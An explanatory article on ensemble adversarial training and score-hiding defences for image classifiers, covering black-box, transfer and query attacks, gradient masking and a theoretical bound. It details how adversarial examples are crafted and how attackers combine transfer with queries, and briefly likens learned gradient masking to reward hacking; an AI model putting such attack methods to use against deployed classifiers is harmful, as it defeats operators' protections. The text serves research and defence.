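# Ensemble adversarial training and hidden scores as defences against black-box attacks

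## How a classifier is attacked by someone who cannot see its weights

Ensemble adversarial training trains an image classifier so that small, deliberate changes to a picture are less likely to fool it. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial training mixes such pictures into the training data or uses them alone. The ensemble version takes some of them from other models, which stay fixed while the classifier learns. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues proposed the method in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) to protect deployed models from black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the model's weights (the numbers a network learns in training). They wrote that resisting an attacker who has the weights would be better, but that black-box security is the more tractable goal.

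Another kind of defence changes only what the classifier returns. Many classifiers return a confidence score for each class along with the label, and an attacker can use these scores to guide the attack. The operator may therefore withhold the scores, or alter them while keeping the label.

### From pixels to a label

A colour image reaches the classifier as a list of brightness values, three per pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. The network turns this list into one raw number per class, called a logit, which can be of any size and can be negative. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The predicted label is the class with the highest logit, which is also the class with the highest probability because softmax preserves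 the order of the classes. The term "scores" covers both logits and probabilities.

The margin, which is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, measures how close the classifier is to changing its answer. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) model the attacker as trying to reduce this margin, and count the attack as successful once it falls below zero.

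Take an invented classifier with three classes and a photograph of a cat. The attacker tries two slightly changed versions of the photograph.

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probabilities | Label | Margin in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0, 3.0, 0.0 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | cat | 1.0 |
| First change | 3.8, 3.2, 0.0 | 0.64, 0.35, 0.01 | cat | 0.6 |
| Second change | 3.3, 3.6, 0.1 | 0.42, 0.56, 0.02 | dog | −0.3 |

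The last row shows an adversarial example. In the middle row the label is still "cat", so an attacker who sees just the label learns only that the attempt failed. An attacker who receives scores also learns that the margin has dropped from 1.0 to 0.6, which means the change brought the input closer to being misclassified.

Returning probabilities instead of logits hides very little of this, because the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. For example, the natural logarithm of 0.72/0.27 is about 1, the original margin.

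### How large a change may be

Without a limit on changes to the image, the task would be trivial, since the attacker could paste in a photograph of a dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which most work on this subject defines as the largest change allowed to any single brightness value. With ε = 16/255, a value of 120 on a scale of 0 to 255 can become anything from 104 to 136. A value of 250 can fall to 234 but can rise only to 255, the top of the scale. The attacker may change every value in the image at once, raising some and lowering others.

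The fraction arises because software usually divides brightness by 255 so that it runs from 0 to 1, which turns 16 steps into about 0.063. Tramèr and colleagues write 16/256, which differs by less than a tenth of a brightness step. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the NIPS 2017 contest between attacks and defences, where the organisers drew the budget for each batch of images at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps.

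An attack's success can depend heavily on its perturbation budget. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, that almost every attack on an ordinary model nearly always succeeds with a budget of 16/255, but that the success rate can fall below 60% at 8/255.

The budget is also a convention, and robustness within it does not carry over to other kinds of change. Tramèr and colleagues tested two classifiers of handwritten digits that held up well against pixel changes within a budget. Rotating each digit by 20 degrees caused less than 5% error by itself. When the attacker rotated each digit and then made the usual small pixel changes, accuracy fell to 65%.

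### What the attacker holds and what comes back

Four kinds of access cover nearly all of the literature.

| Attack | What the attacker holds | What the target returns | Usual measure of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target's weights | Everything, including exact gradients | Local computation |
| Transfer | A different model | Nothing before the final attempt | Local computation; no queries |
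| Score-based | An image and permission to query | Scores for some or all classes | Queries |
| Label-only | An image and permission to query | The predicted class | Queries |

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which gives, for each brightness value, how fast the classifier's error would grow if that value rose slightly. Single-step attacks compute the gradient once and change every value as far as the budget permits. Multi-step attacks make a small change, recompute the gradient, and repeat. Tramèr and colleagues formally define the white-box attacker as also having the training data, the training procedure and the random numbers used in training. Despite this access, a white-box attacker can do worse than one with less access because of gradient masking, in which the local gradient is a poor guide to adversarial examples that still exist nearby.

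In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads another model, runs a white-box attack on it, and sends the resulting images to the target. This works because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kurakin and colleagues report that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the models and the data. Tramèr and colleagues define the attacker as someone who knows the target's architecture and training procedure and can collect similar data, but cannot see its weights or query it. In their experiments, they gave the attacker slightly more access by providing the target's own training data.

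Transfer attacks are attractive because they need no queries to the target, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, links the amount of research on them to this advantage. Sometimes the attacker has no other option, and Suya and colleagues give the example of someone writing malware to get past a victim's filter without being able to test it on the filter first. Withholding scores does not protect against transfer attacks, since the attacker never reads the scores.

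Score-based attacks need no second model. Fu and colleagues describe the standard loop. The attacker starts from a correctly classified image, generates a candidate within the budget, submits it, and computes the margin from the returned scores. If the margin has fallen, the attacker continues from the candidate; otherwise, the attacker discards it. The loop ends when the margin drops below zero or the query limit is reached. Some attacks choose candidates at random, while others use the scores to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute.

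A label-only attacker (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label") cannot run that loop, because they can detect a change in the margin only when its sign flips. Instead, the attacker usually starts with an image that the target already misclassifies and moves it towards the original photograph, checking at each step that it keeps the wrong label.

Attacks that see only labels need more queries than attacks that see scores, but estimates of the difference vary. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports dozens of queries for a strong score-based attack and thousands with labels alone, while *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) says that label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands. In their survey, Suya and colleagues instead compare success rates at a fixed number of queries. In a discussion centred on targeted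 attacks, where the attacker insists on one particular wrong label, they give the best label-only attack a success rate of 20% at 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores succeed almost every time. Dozens of queries should be taken as the favourable case for score-based attacks, since a well-known one, the Square Attack, needed 2,317 on average in another comparison in the same survey.

The number of queries matters because a service may limit them or charge for each one, and because thousands of nearly identical images from one account look suspicious. These constraints do not always apply. Suya and colleagues mention a model that runs inside an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own machine, where the weights stay secret but queries are unlimited.

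Transfer attacks send no queries, but they still take computing time, and their success rate depends partly on how long they run. The survey criticises the practice of stopping every attack after the same number of steps, since some attacks take much longer per step than others. In its tests, one transfer attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for longer, and it still finished sooner than a slower attack that had taken only 40 steps.

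An attacker can also combine the four kinds of access. One with some local models can try transferred examples first and query the target only on the images where those fail. With four local models, this reduced the Square Attack's average from 2,317 queries to 117, and the success rate was 100% in both cases. A defender who measures resistance to transfer and resistance to queries separately may therefore overestimate how many queries an attacker who uses both needs.

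### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and designs the attack around it. Fu and colleagues discuss a simple case in which the operator alters the scores so that, over certain ranges, the published margin goes up when the true one goes down. An attacker running the standard loop will then keep the wrong candidates, but one who knows about the trick can reverse the rule and keep the candidates that raise the published margin, without ever seeing the weights.

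Researchers publish such ideas, so it is reasonable to assume that attackers know them. Tramèr and colleagues therefore allow their transfer attacker to know that the target went through ensemble adversarial training and what architectures the other models involved have.

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) uses "adaptive" more narrowly. In its "adaptive black-box attack", the attacker discards the labels of a training set, gets new ones by querying the defended classifier, trains a local copy on the relabelled data, and transfers adversarial examples from the copy to the classifier. The queries tailor the attack to the defence, but the procedure is the same for every defence, and an attacker who had studied a particular one might do better. The attack is therefore a weaker test than "adaptive" suggests elsewhere.

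### Error rate, accuracy under attack, success rate

Researchers report results in three ways that are easy to confuse. The error rate is the share of all test images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack, and accuracy under attack is the share it still gets right. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieved its aim. This rate usually has a different denominator because, as Suya and colleagues point out, evaluations of black-box attacks generally count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

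Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test images right. An attack makes it misclassify 80 of those 800, and it still gets the other 200 wrong.

- The error rate is 280/1,000, or 28%.
- Accuracy under attack is 72%.
- The attack success rate is 80/800, or 10%.

The same classifier under the same attack can have a 28% error rate in one paper and a 10% attack success rate in another, and a reader who compares only the percentages might think the second paper's classifier is far more robust. If e₀ is the error rate without the attack and e₁ is the error rate with it, the success rate is (e₁ − e₀)/(1 − e₀), provided that no image misclassified at the start becomes correctly classified by accident.

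The correction matters for the original results on ensemble adversarial training because Tramèr and colleagues report error rates over all test inputs. Before any attack, the models they trained with the method misclassified between 20.2% and 24.2% of photographs from ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled images. The choice of test images also affects measured accuracy. One of these models correctly classified 79.8% of the ordinary test set, but 97.9% of the unaltered images at the NIPS contest. The organisers had deliberately picked easy images, which partly explains the high accuracy under attack at the contest.

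The contest's attack score counted every image that a defence got wrong, including any it would have got wrong without an attack, so "success" there is closer to an error rate. Its defence score was an average over all submitted attacks, which is the wrong measure if the attacker can choose the method. The winning defence averaged 95.3% accuracy but only 11.8% against the most effective attack on it.

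Mahmood and colleagues prefer to compare defences by how much accuracy each one adds under attack. They run the same attack on an undefended network, report its accuracy, and subtract that from the defended network's accuracy. This avoids crediting a defence with robustness that is due to a weak attack. If a defended network keeps 72% accuracy and the undefended one keeps 70%, the defence has added only two percentage points.

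### Training on several models and deploying several models

Despite its name, ensemble adversarial training produces one classifier. The other models supply altered images while it learns, and the operator can delete those models afterwards. A user's query goes through only the trained classifier, which returns one set of scores and takes no more computation to run than an undefended network of the same design.

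Other defences run several models and combine their outputs. Among the nine defences that Mahmood and colleagues tested, Ensemble Diversity averages the outputs of networks trained to disagree about the less likely classes. Buffer Zones, another of the nine, gives each classifier a differently transformed version of the image and flags the image as adversarial unless all the classifiers agree. Running several models multiplies the computation needed for each query, and Buffer Zones can also flag unmodified images.

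Attackers also run ensembles on their own machines. For its untargeted entry, the team that won both attack tracks at the NIPS contest attacked a weighted average of the logits of eight models. The theory was that an image that fools many models at once is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen.

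## 2014 to early 2017: fast adversarial training and gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues designed ensemble adversarial training to fix a fault in an older method, which trains a network on adversarial examples made with its own gradients. By late 2016 the older method appeared to work on ImageNet, but the usual test could not detect the fault, which came from a shortcut researchers took to make the training computationally practical.

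### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to lower its loss. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Adversarial training aims to lower the loss on the worst version of each image that the perturbation budget allows:

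min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the change added to the image, and E is the average over all images. The attacker solves the inner problem, choosing δ to maximise the loss, and the defender solves the outer one, training the network to minimise that maximum. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) trained small networks on this objective in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) later based a general account of attacks and defences on it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The objective is attractive because, if the worst-case loss on an image is small, no permitted change to that image will fool the network, whichever attack produced it.

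The training program alternates between the two problems. For each image, it searches for a δ that makes the loss high, holds that δ fixed, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + δ. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst δ also gives a direction for lowering the maximum loss. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and that the search finds the true maximum. Neural networks meet neither condition exactly, but the procedure still worked in the group's experiments, where the search for δ was thorough.

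A weak search finds a δ where the loss is at most the true maximum, so training minimises only a lower bound on that maximum. The bound can fall because the maximum has fallen or because the search has become worse at finding it, and the training loss looks the same in both cases.

### One gradient instead of twenty

The training program has to make new adversarial examples at every update, because the weights have changed since the last one. The earliest attacks solved a slow optimisation problem for each image, which made this impractical. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

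x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient ∇ₓL. If three entries are 0.8, −0.0003 and 0.02, the attack changes the corresponding input values by +ε, −ε and +ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a crude step does damage. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n brightness values, and the weights have average size m. FGSM moves every value by ε in the harmful direction, so the score shifts by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 brightness values. With ε = 16/255 and weights all of size 0.05, the score shifts by about 9.6, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by less than 0.2.

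FGSM finds the exact worst case for a linear model but only approximates it for a neural network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough for the approximation to be good. Later evidence counts against that argument. Many networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces. The network was also less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

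Single-step attacks still required much less computation. They need one gradient computation per image, whereas the multi-step attacks that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* needed 20 when each pixel could change by up to 16 brightness levels.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, weighting clean images and their FGSM versions equally. The error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The new network's error rate was slightly higher, at 19.6%, on FGSM images made on the original network. In hindsight this was an early sign of the fault, but a gap of less than two percentage points on one small data set was easy to overlook.

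Kurakin and colleagues preferred a variant that aims at the class the network considers least likely, which they call "step l.l." and Tramèr and colleagues call Step-LL:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

Here y_LL is the class with the lowest probability. The sign is negative because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for a wrong class, which makes that class more probable.

They avoided plain FGSM because a network that they trained and tested on FGSM images classified 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by 8 brightness steps correctly, but only 76.6% of clean images. They called this label leaking, and their explanation was that FGSM uses the true label in its formula and leaves a recognisable trace of it in the picture. The effect disappeared with Step-LL, which does not use the true label.

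### The ImageNet model and the case for black-box security

Earlier studies of adversarial training had relied on small data sets, but Kurakin and colleagues used it to train Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet. Fifty machines each processed 32 images per update, 16 of them altered by Step-LL using the network's current weights. Each altered image counted 0.3 times as much as a clean one, so the altered half carried about 23% of the total weight. The researchers chose each image's maximum pixel change at random between 0 and 16 brightness steps, because networks trained with one fixed maximum resisted only attacks of that size.

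After about 150,000 updates, the network seemed close to immune to single-step attacks. The single-step attack Step-LL, at 16 brightness steps, reduced an ordinary Inception v3's accuracy from 78.4% to 29.5%, but reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 77.6% to 73.9%. Multi-step attacks still defeated the trained network, and the strongest left it with 1.5% accuracy, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary one. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples, but they gained nothing from the extra computation and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

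Kurakin and colleagues still expected the network to have some protection against black-box attackers, because the multi-step examples that defeated it transferred badly. At 16 brightness steps, between 47% and 59% of successful FGSM examples made on one network also fooled another, compared with between 9% and 15% for the multi-step version of Step-LL. An attacker without the weights would therefore have to choose between single-step examples, which transferred well but which the network seemed to resist, and multi-step examples, which mostly failed to transfer. They called this protection "indirect robustness".

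The argument has a gap because they did not test the adversarially trained network on single-step examples made on another network, which a transfer attacker would use. They measured transfer only between networks without adversarial training, and they tested the adversarially trained network on single-step examples made from its own gradients.

Their results also hinted at gradient masking. The adversarially trained network scored 73.5% when Step-LL could change each value by 2 brightness steps, and 74.5% when it could change each by 8. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one permits, so accuracy under the worst possible attack cannot rise as the budget grows. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a single long step can overshoot on any network. The ordinary network's accuracy also rose a little between 8 and 16 brightness steps, from 27.2% to 29.5%.

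### More errors under another model's attack

Tramèr and colleagues ran the missing experiment on the same adversarially trained network. Single-step attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/256 caused an error rate of 26.6% when computed on the network itself and 36.3% when computed on Inception v4 and transferred.

In these results, the attacker with the weights did worse than the attacker without them. This should never happen, because an attacker with the weights can do anything that an attacker without them can do. When the attacker with the weights took a small random step before computing the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%.

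| Attack | Error rate, ordinary Inception v3 | Error rate, adversarially trained | Success rate, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 22.0% | – |
| One step on its own gradient | about 70% | 26.6% | 6% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | about 44% | 36.3% | 18% |
| Random step, then one step on its own gradient | 80.0% | 64.8% | 55% |

The last column excludes images that the network got wrong without any attack. Measured by its own single-step attack, adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from roughly 61% to 6%. Against the transferred attack, it cut the rate only from about 28% to 18%. The training helped a black-box defender, but much less than the original test implied.

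### How a weak attack lowers the training loss

Tramèr and colleagues traced the contradiction to the training objective, which rewards low loss on single-step examples. A network can achieve this as intended, by having no adversarial examples within the budget, or it can remain much like an undefended network but have a gradient that points in a harmless direction. They call the second outcome a degenerate minimum, and their experiments suggested that adversarial training ends up closer to it than to the intended result.

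Each weight update lowers the loss on the examples the last attack produced, without directly optimising for a weak attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent on the FGSM objective cannot account for how the attack will respond to a change in the weights. But once the attack produces easy examples, they add little to the loss, and there is almost no remaining pressure to change the model.

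A one-dimensional example shows how little a network has to change for this to happen. Let t be the distance moved along some direction from the original image, with a budget that allows t between −1 and 1, and suppose that the margin is

m(t) = 1 − t + 0.02·sin(100t)

Without the sine term, the margin would fall steadily from 1 at the original image to 0 at t = 1. The sine term adds a ripple that never changes the margin by more than 0.02. The slope, however, is

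m′(t) = −1 + 2·cos(100t)

which equals +1 at t = 0. To an attacker who computes the exact gradient there, the margin appears to rise with t, so a single-step attack moves as far as it can the other way. It arrives at t = −1, where the margin is about 2.01 and the classifier is more certain than it was at the start. The adversarial example is at t = 1, where the margin is about −0.01. The ripple has barely moved the point at which the label changes, but it has reversed the gradient.

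An attacker can avoid being misled by the ripple by comparing the exact margins at two points some distance apart, without using a gradient. The margin at t = 0.1 is 0.9 + 0.02·sin(10), or about 0.889, so the average slope from 0 to 0.1 is (0.889 − 1)/0.1, or about −1.11. This has the right sign and is close to the underlying slope of −1. Over a step of length h, the ripple can distort the estimate by at most 0.02/h, which is 0.2 here.

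Starting from a random point also helps the attacker. The slope has the wrong sign only where cos(100t) is above ½, which is one third of each ripple, so an attacker who moves to a random position on the ripple before computing the gradient gets the right direction two times out of three.

Real networks are less regular than this, but measurements show similar behaviour. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss of an adversarially trained digit classifier around an image, it rose sharply for a very small move along the network's own gradient and then hardly changed. A move along another network's gradient reached an adversarial example. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, also from 2017, reports a closer match to the sine example. On networks trained with single-step examples, moving between about 1 and 3 brightness steps along the gradient could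 lower the loss the attack was meant to raise. The paper also reports label leaking when the attack did not use the true label, and treats it as a natural result of single-step training. On this account, label leaking does not require a trace of the label in the picture.

### Comparing one step with many

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether adversarial training weakens the single-step attack on Inception v3. They divided the loss after one step by the loss after a multi-step attack, a ratio that should fall if training weakens the single-step attack. The ratio was 19% for the ordinary network and 7% for the adversarially trained one.

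A single step on the ordinary network attained 19% of the best achievable loss, a shortfall of 81%. The paper describes this as coming "within 19%" of that loss, which would literally mean a shortfall of only 19%. Under that reading, the change from 19% to 7% would mean that adversarial training had made the single-step attack better, which is the opposite of the paper's argument.

Suppose, for illustration, that a multi-step attack lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.001, a loss of 6.9. A single step that attains 19% of that loss reaches 1.3, which means a probability of 0.27, and the label may well have changed. At 7%, the loss is 0.48 and the probability is 0.62, so the classifier is still right. An attacker only needs to change the label, and the loss keeps rising long after that, so a step that attains only 19% of the loss could still make the ordinary network misclassify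 about 70% of images.

The directions of the single-step and multi-step perturbations also diverged, with their similarity falling from 0.13 to 0.02 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random perturbations of an Inception v3 input, which has 268,203 brightness values, would typically score about 0.002, so the single step on the ordinary network was a rough but informative guide to the multi-step direction. Adversarial training removed most of that information. Both measurements use the multi-step attack as a stand-in for the true worst case. If that attack also fell short of the worst case, the true ratios are even lower.

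### The random-step attack

The random step that raised the error rate to 64.8% fits within the usual budget. The attacker spends part of it, α, on random changes and the remainder on a gradient step from the new position:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L at x′)

For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues set α to half of ε and used Step-LL for the gradient step. The attack still computes only one gradient. Its advantage cannot come from the shorter gradient step, because FGSM with a budget of ε − α did worse than FGSM with the full budget on every network they tried.

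The random step also raised the error rate of ordinary networks, by about 10 percentage points compared with 38 for the adversarially trained network. Ordinary networks therefore have some local roughness too, but adversarial training greatly increased it.

The random step makes transfer attacks weaker. Examples made on Inception v4 with the random step gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 31.4%, compared with 36.3% without it. The attack is most useful for diagnosis, because it shows that there were still adversarial examples close to the original images and that the network's gradient at those images did not lead to them.

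### Gradient masking without anyone intending it

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, first released in 2016, had already introduced a term for defences of this kind, gradient masking, which it applied to any defence that makes a model robust only to very small changes. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the transfer attack in that paper defeated adversarial training only when the attacker used larger perturbations than those used in training, so it left open whether a network was safe against perturbations no larger than those it was trained on. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, published in November 2016, the same month as the ImageNet results, warned that transfer attacks can evade any defence that makes adversarial examples harder to construct without correcting the model's underlying mistakes.

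A random forest is an extreme case, since it classifies by a vote among decision trees and has no gradient to compute. Tramèr and colleagues trained one with 100 trees that labelled 97.1% of clean digits correctly. FGSM examples made on a neural network transferred to it 99% of the time.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an influential paper, distinguishes defences whose design necessarily breaks the gradient from those that learn to make it point the wrong way, and cites Tramèr and colleagues for the second kind. Learned masking is harder to notice because nobody designs it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) mentions a comparison with reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well on its training measure without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. It also argues that masking is a matter of degree and proposes ways to quantify it.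 This approach suits a network that had gained some real resistance to transferred attacks along with a misleading gradient.

Two other explanations for the contradiction do not fit all the results. One is that adversarial training made the gradient too small to use, as some earlier defences had done, but the average size of the gradient on ImageNet rose from 0.10 to 0.17. The other is that the network overfitted, learning to resist only the particular examples it saw in training. Mądry and colleagues favour this explanation for networks trained on FGSM with large budgets. It accounts for the success of multi-step attacks, but not for why examples made on the adversarially trained network were less effective against other networks, which had never been trained on them. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the single-step examples made on an ordinary Inception v3, and 31.1% of those made on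 the adversarially trained one.

The digit classifiers provided more direct evidence that the attack had become easy to resist. The perturbation often traced the outline of the digit. When Tramèr and colleagues replaced the whole image with the sign of the gradient, an adversarially trained network still identified 43% of the digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

Single-step training does not always end this way. Tramèr and colleagues trained four digit classifiers, each on its own FGSM examples. One had, as expected, a higher error rate under its own single-step attack (11.6%) than under any of twelve transferred attacks (at most 8.9%). Its first layer randomly deleted a fifth of the pixels during training, which may have made its gradient harder to distort. Another had an error rate of 3.7% under its own attack and as much as 29.3% under a transferred one.

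Tramèr and colleagues trained digit classifiers on examples from a stronger, random-step version of FGSM, but gained no robustness to either that attack or plain FGSM, although later researchers did get single-step training to work. Tramèr's team turned instead to adversarial examples from other, fixed models, whose gradients the network in training cannot alter.

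## 2017: training on adversarial examples made on other models

Ensemble adversarial training keeps most of the earlier ImageNet training procedure but changes the source of the adversarial examples. It generates them on several ordinary pretrained classifiers, which stay fixed, as well as on the network being trained. That network must learn to label all of them correctly.

### One training batch at a time

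Tramèr and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers in this way, two with the Inception v3 design and one with the larger Inception ResNet v2 design. They used a third design, ResNet v2, only as a fixed model.

| Network in training | Fixed models | Share of altered images made on the network itself |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50 layers) | 1/3 |
| Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50 layers), Inception ResNet v2 | 1/4 |
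| Inception ResNet v2 | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 | 1/3 |

A fixed model can have the same design as the network in training, but it has its own weights. The two Inception v3 networks are called "ens3" and "ens4" for short. The number in each name includes the network itself as a source of adversarial examples, so "ens3" was trained with two fixed models and "ens4" with three.

Each batch goes through four steps:

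1. The program reads 16 labelled images on each machine.
2. It picks one source at random, either the network in training or one of the fixed models.
3. It runs Step-LL, the single-step attack that aims at the least likely class, on that source for half of the images. The altered versions replace the originals, and the other half stay clean.
4. It adjusts the weights of the network in training to lower the loss on the whole batch.

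Because the choice in the second step is random, a photograph appears in different forms during training. With two fixed models and 280 passes through the data, each photograph appears clean about 140 times and in each of its three altered forms about 47 times.

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the practice of replacing half the batch with adversarial examples. They used batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values according to their average over the batch, and found that clean and adversarial images should share a batch. On ImageNet, this mixture also worked better than replacing the entire batch, which earlier researchers had done on small data sets.

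A fixed model's gradient at a given photograph never changes, so the program can compute it once and store it instead of recomputing it in each pass through the data. Step-LL needs only the sign of each entry, which takes one bit. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 brightness values, so the signs take about 34 kilobytes per photograph, or about 43 gigabytes per fixed model for the roughly 1.28 million training photographs. This works only if each photograph enters training in the same form every time. Random cropping, a common way to vary training images, would change the gradients.

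If the gradients are stored and there are n sources in all, only one batch in n needs a new gradient computation to make its adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues pointed this out, but they kept all the models in memory and computed the gradients during training. This forced them to cut the batch from 32 images per machine to 16.

Training also took longer. The two Inception v3 networks needed 280 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 187 for the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on its own examples. On 50 machines, this is about 360 million images instead of 240 million. The Inception ResNet v2 network needed 175 epochs, compared with about 160 for an ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the longer training to both the harder adversarial examples and the smaller batches, but they did not test the two separately.

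A rough count suggests that storing gradients would not quite have offset the computation added by the extra epochs. If one forward and backward pass on an image is one unit of computation, ordinary single-step adversarial training takes 1.5 units per image, because every image needs a pass to update the weights and half of the images need another to make the adversarial example. With two fixed models and stored gradients, this falls to about 1.17 units per image, but training on one and a half times as many images makes the total about 17% higher than for ordinary adversarial training. The difference might disappear if larger batches shortened the training.

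### What a fixed source changes

In ordinary adversarial training, the loss on an altered image depends on the network's weights θ in two places:

L(θ, x + δ(θ), y)

The weights determine how the network classifies the altered image, and they also determine the change δ, since the attack computes δ from the network's own gradient. The loss can therefore fall because the network classifies better or because its gradient now produces a harmless δ. If the adversarial example comes from a fixed model with weights φ, the loss is

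L(θ, x + δ(φ), y)

and θ appears only once. However the network changes, it receives the same altered image, and the loss falls only if it gives the correct class a higher probability on that image.

With the rippled margin m(t) = 1 − t + 0.02·sin(100t), the network's own single-step attack goes the wrong way, to t = −1, so the training loss is low. Suppose a fixed model has a similar margin without the ripple. Its attack goes the right way, to t = 1, where the network's margin is about −0.01, so the network misclassifies the image. Adding ripples around t = 0 would not correct this, so training has to raise the margin at t = 1.

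Tramèr and colleagues considered two other ways to prevent the shortcut. One was to search more thoroughly for each adversarial example, using multiple steps, which they rejected for ImageNet because it required too much computation. The other was to train a second network to produce the examples, as Baluja and Fischer had proposed. They expected this to need careful tuning, because either network could become too strong for the other and bring back the same problem.

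"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" argues that examples from a fixed model approximate the worst case well because adversarial examples transfer. This is optimistic, since on an ordinary Inception v3, a single step transferred from Inception v4 caused far fewer errors than a single step on the network's own gradient. Transferred examples can find real weaknesses and still be much weaker than the worst attack possible with access to the weights. Training on them directly rewards resistance to transferred examples, and any resistance to white-box attacks would be a by-product.

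The shortcut also still partly works, because a third or a quarter of the altered images are made using the network being trained. A misleading gradient lowers the loss on those images but not on the others. The finished networks still had some gradient masking, though less than the one trained only on its own examples.

A network might also score well without becoming robust by overfitting to the models that supply its adversarial examples. For any one photograph, a fixed model supplies a single direction of change, which stays the same throughout training. A large network might learn to recognise the patterns that two or three models leave in pictures while remaining vulnerable to those left by other models, and using fixed models does nothing to prevent this. Whether the method protects a deployed classifier depends on how well resistance to the models used in training carries over to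 the models that attackers hold.

### A theorem about future attackers

Tramèr and colleagues approached this question through domain adaptation, the study of how a model trained on data from some sources performs on data from another. A typical case is a medical classifier trained on scans from three hospitals and used in a fourth. In ensemble adversarial training, each attack is a source whose data are random photographs altered by that attack, with their original labels.

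Informally, their theorem considers a network that resists the attacks it was trained on. Its error on a future attack is then bounded, provided that the future attack is not "much stronger", on average, than those used in training. The formal version, in an appendix, is a corollary of a known result. Let A₁, …, A_k be the training attacks and A* the future one. Let R̂ be the network's average loss on its N training examples and R* its expected loss on images from A*. With probability at least 1 − η, every network h in the class H satisfies

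|R̂(h) − R*(h)| ≤ disc + 2·R_N(H) + O(√(ln(1/η)/N))

The last two terms also appear in theorems about ordinary learning. R_N(H), the Rademacher complexity, measures how well networks in the class can fit random labels on N examples, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The last term accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative set of training examples.

The term that depends on the attacker is disc, the discrepancy:

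disc = (1/k) Σᵢ max over h₁, h₂ of |P(h₁ and h₂ agree on images from Aᵢ) − P(h₁ and h₂ agree on images from A*)|

The discrepancy compares how often two networks give the same label on images from one attack and on images from the other, using the pair of networks for which the difference is largest. Suppose there is one training attack, and some pair of networks agrees on 90% of that attack's images but only 40% of the images from a new attack. The discrepancy is then at least 0.5. If the loss is the error rate, a network with a 10% error rate in training could have a 60% error rate under the new attack without contradicting the theorem.

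The formal condition is that the future attack should not be too different from the training attacks, which is not quite the same as saying it should not be much stronger. A very weak attack can also have a large discrepancy from the training attacks, although it would do no harm. The theorem also covers an attacker who exceeds the perturbation budget or rotates the image, but the discrepancy may then be so large that the bound is useless.

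Tramèr and colleagues simplified the proof by assuming that the network trains only on examples from the fixed models, without clean images or examples of its own. They believe the result extends easily to the full method. More seriously, they never estimated the discrepancy for any pair of attacks, so the theorem does not give a number for any real attacker.

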